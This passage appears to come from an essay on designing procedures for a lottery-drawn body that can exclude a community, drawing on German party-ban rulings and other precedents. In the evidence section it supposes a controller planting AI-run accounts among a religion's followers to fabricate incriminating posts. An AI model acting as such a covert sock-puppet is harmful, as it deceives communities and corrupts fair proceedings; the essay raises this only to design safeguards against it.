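Germany separates the power to accuse a party from the power to ban it. The Federal Ministry of the Interior's *Banning political parties* explains that majority parties could otherwise get rid of unwanted competitors. The weakness, as with the AfD, is that the accused party may gain influence over the bodies entitled to apply for a ban.

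Suppose any five members of a body of 40 can open a case. The controller then needs 36 allies to block every case and five to open one of its own. If opening a case took 14 members, the controller would need 27 allies to block every case and 14 to open one. I would choose the threshold of five, since opening a case doesn't deprive anyone of anything, although an accusation alone may frighten a small community.

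Screening can stop weak cases early. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Proceedings Concerning the Prohibition of Political Parties* describes a preliminary stage in which judges assess an application's prospects from the written record. A permanent screening committee on the body would be an obvious target for the controller, so the body could instead draw five screeners by lot for each case and let the case proceed unless four of them reject it.

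The lottery body needs a separate group that can call a panel. It could draw 25 people each year for this and let members of the public petition them.

The charter also has to say whether anyone can bring a failed case again. When the first attempt to ban the NPD collapsed, three judges noted that the applicants could try again without new facts, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Discontinuation of proceedings regarding the prohibition of the National Democratic Party* (2003). If the controller had raised public support for excluding the religion to 60 percent, it would have a 10 percent chance of winning before each new lottery panel, and a 64 percent chance of winning at least once in ten tries. But if nobody could repeat a failed case, one failed vote to exclude the controller's programme would protect it from any later attempt.

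The best answer is probably to limit who can apply. Anyone who lost a case could not bring it again for ten years, but somebody else could. Every sponsor would have to declare who paid for the application, since the controller might otherwise reapply through a new ally each time.

### Who words the question

In the shipping talks, delegates approved an outline put forward by the chair of the emissions negotiations. Carbon Brief reports that the outline included a new way for shipowners to comply, modelled on an idea from a group of countries that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq. Opponents of the original framework thus got some of their terms into the text that may replace it.

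The body could take the job of drafting the question away from the chair. The applicant and the accused tradition would each write a version, and a small group drawn by lot would choose one without changing its wording. Major League Baseball's salary arbitrators similarly choose either the player's figure or the club's. Both sides have a reason to be moderate, because an extreme version will probably lose.

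Each version should list practices it covers and practices it does not, including the applicant's own. A controller that wanted to exclude the community with the digital servants would then have to say whether the text covered its own workers. Once members had approved a text, anyone who wanted to change it would have to start again.

### What counts as evidence

A charter could copy the safeguards for party-ban cases in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017*. During a case, the state may not have informants among the party's leaders or spy on its defence strategy. An application to ban a party may not depend mainly on material that informants played a crucial role in writing. Ordinary members' words count against a party only if they spoke in a political context and the party approved or condoned what they said.

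In the first NPD case, informants made up fewer than 15 percent of the party's leaders. A controller could plant far more AI-run accounts among the religion's followers, but under the rule about ordinary members, those accounts' posts would count for little unless the religion's real leaders endorsed them.

According to the judgment, a party also cannot be banned for its views alone; it must actively work against the democratic order. The body should require actions too, but not a prospect of taking power.

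### A checklist for judging a charter

Readers can use these questions to check a draft charter, starting with enforcement, because a controller that can safely ignore the body gains nothing by capturing it.

| Question | What a good charter provides |
|---|---|
| What happens if the controller ignores a ruling? | Named governments have promised a response, and they hold something the controller still needs |
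| Who can bring a case? | A small group of members can, and the controller cannot stop every such group |
| Who can bring a failed case again? | Anyone except the applicants who lost it, who must wait |
| Who words the question? | Both sides submit a text, and a group drawn by lot picks one |
| What are the grounds for exclusion? | A short list, written before any case, that requires actions as well as beliefs |
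| Who produced the evidence? | Applicants must show that it does not come from people or AI systems they control |
| Two-thirds of whom? | The text says whether absences and abstentions count, and uses the same rule for procedural decisions that hurt the accused |
| How can members postpone a case? | A majority of all members must agree, only once, and there is a final date for the vote |
| Who picked each member, and who can remove or reward them? | No single source stands behind enough members to block an exclusion |
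| Who can learn members' names and votes? | The charter assumes that the controller can, unless the organisers have tested otherwise |
| Whose AI do members use? | They have advisers from rival developers, which independent examiners have tested |
| What happens if no side wins enough votes? | The charter names the result, and a lesser penalty is available |
| What happens to an excluded share? | It stays in a reserve, and the exclusion lapses unless members renew it |
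| Who can change these rules? | Changing them takes more votes than an exclusion, and no change applies to a case already under way |
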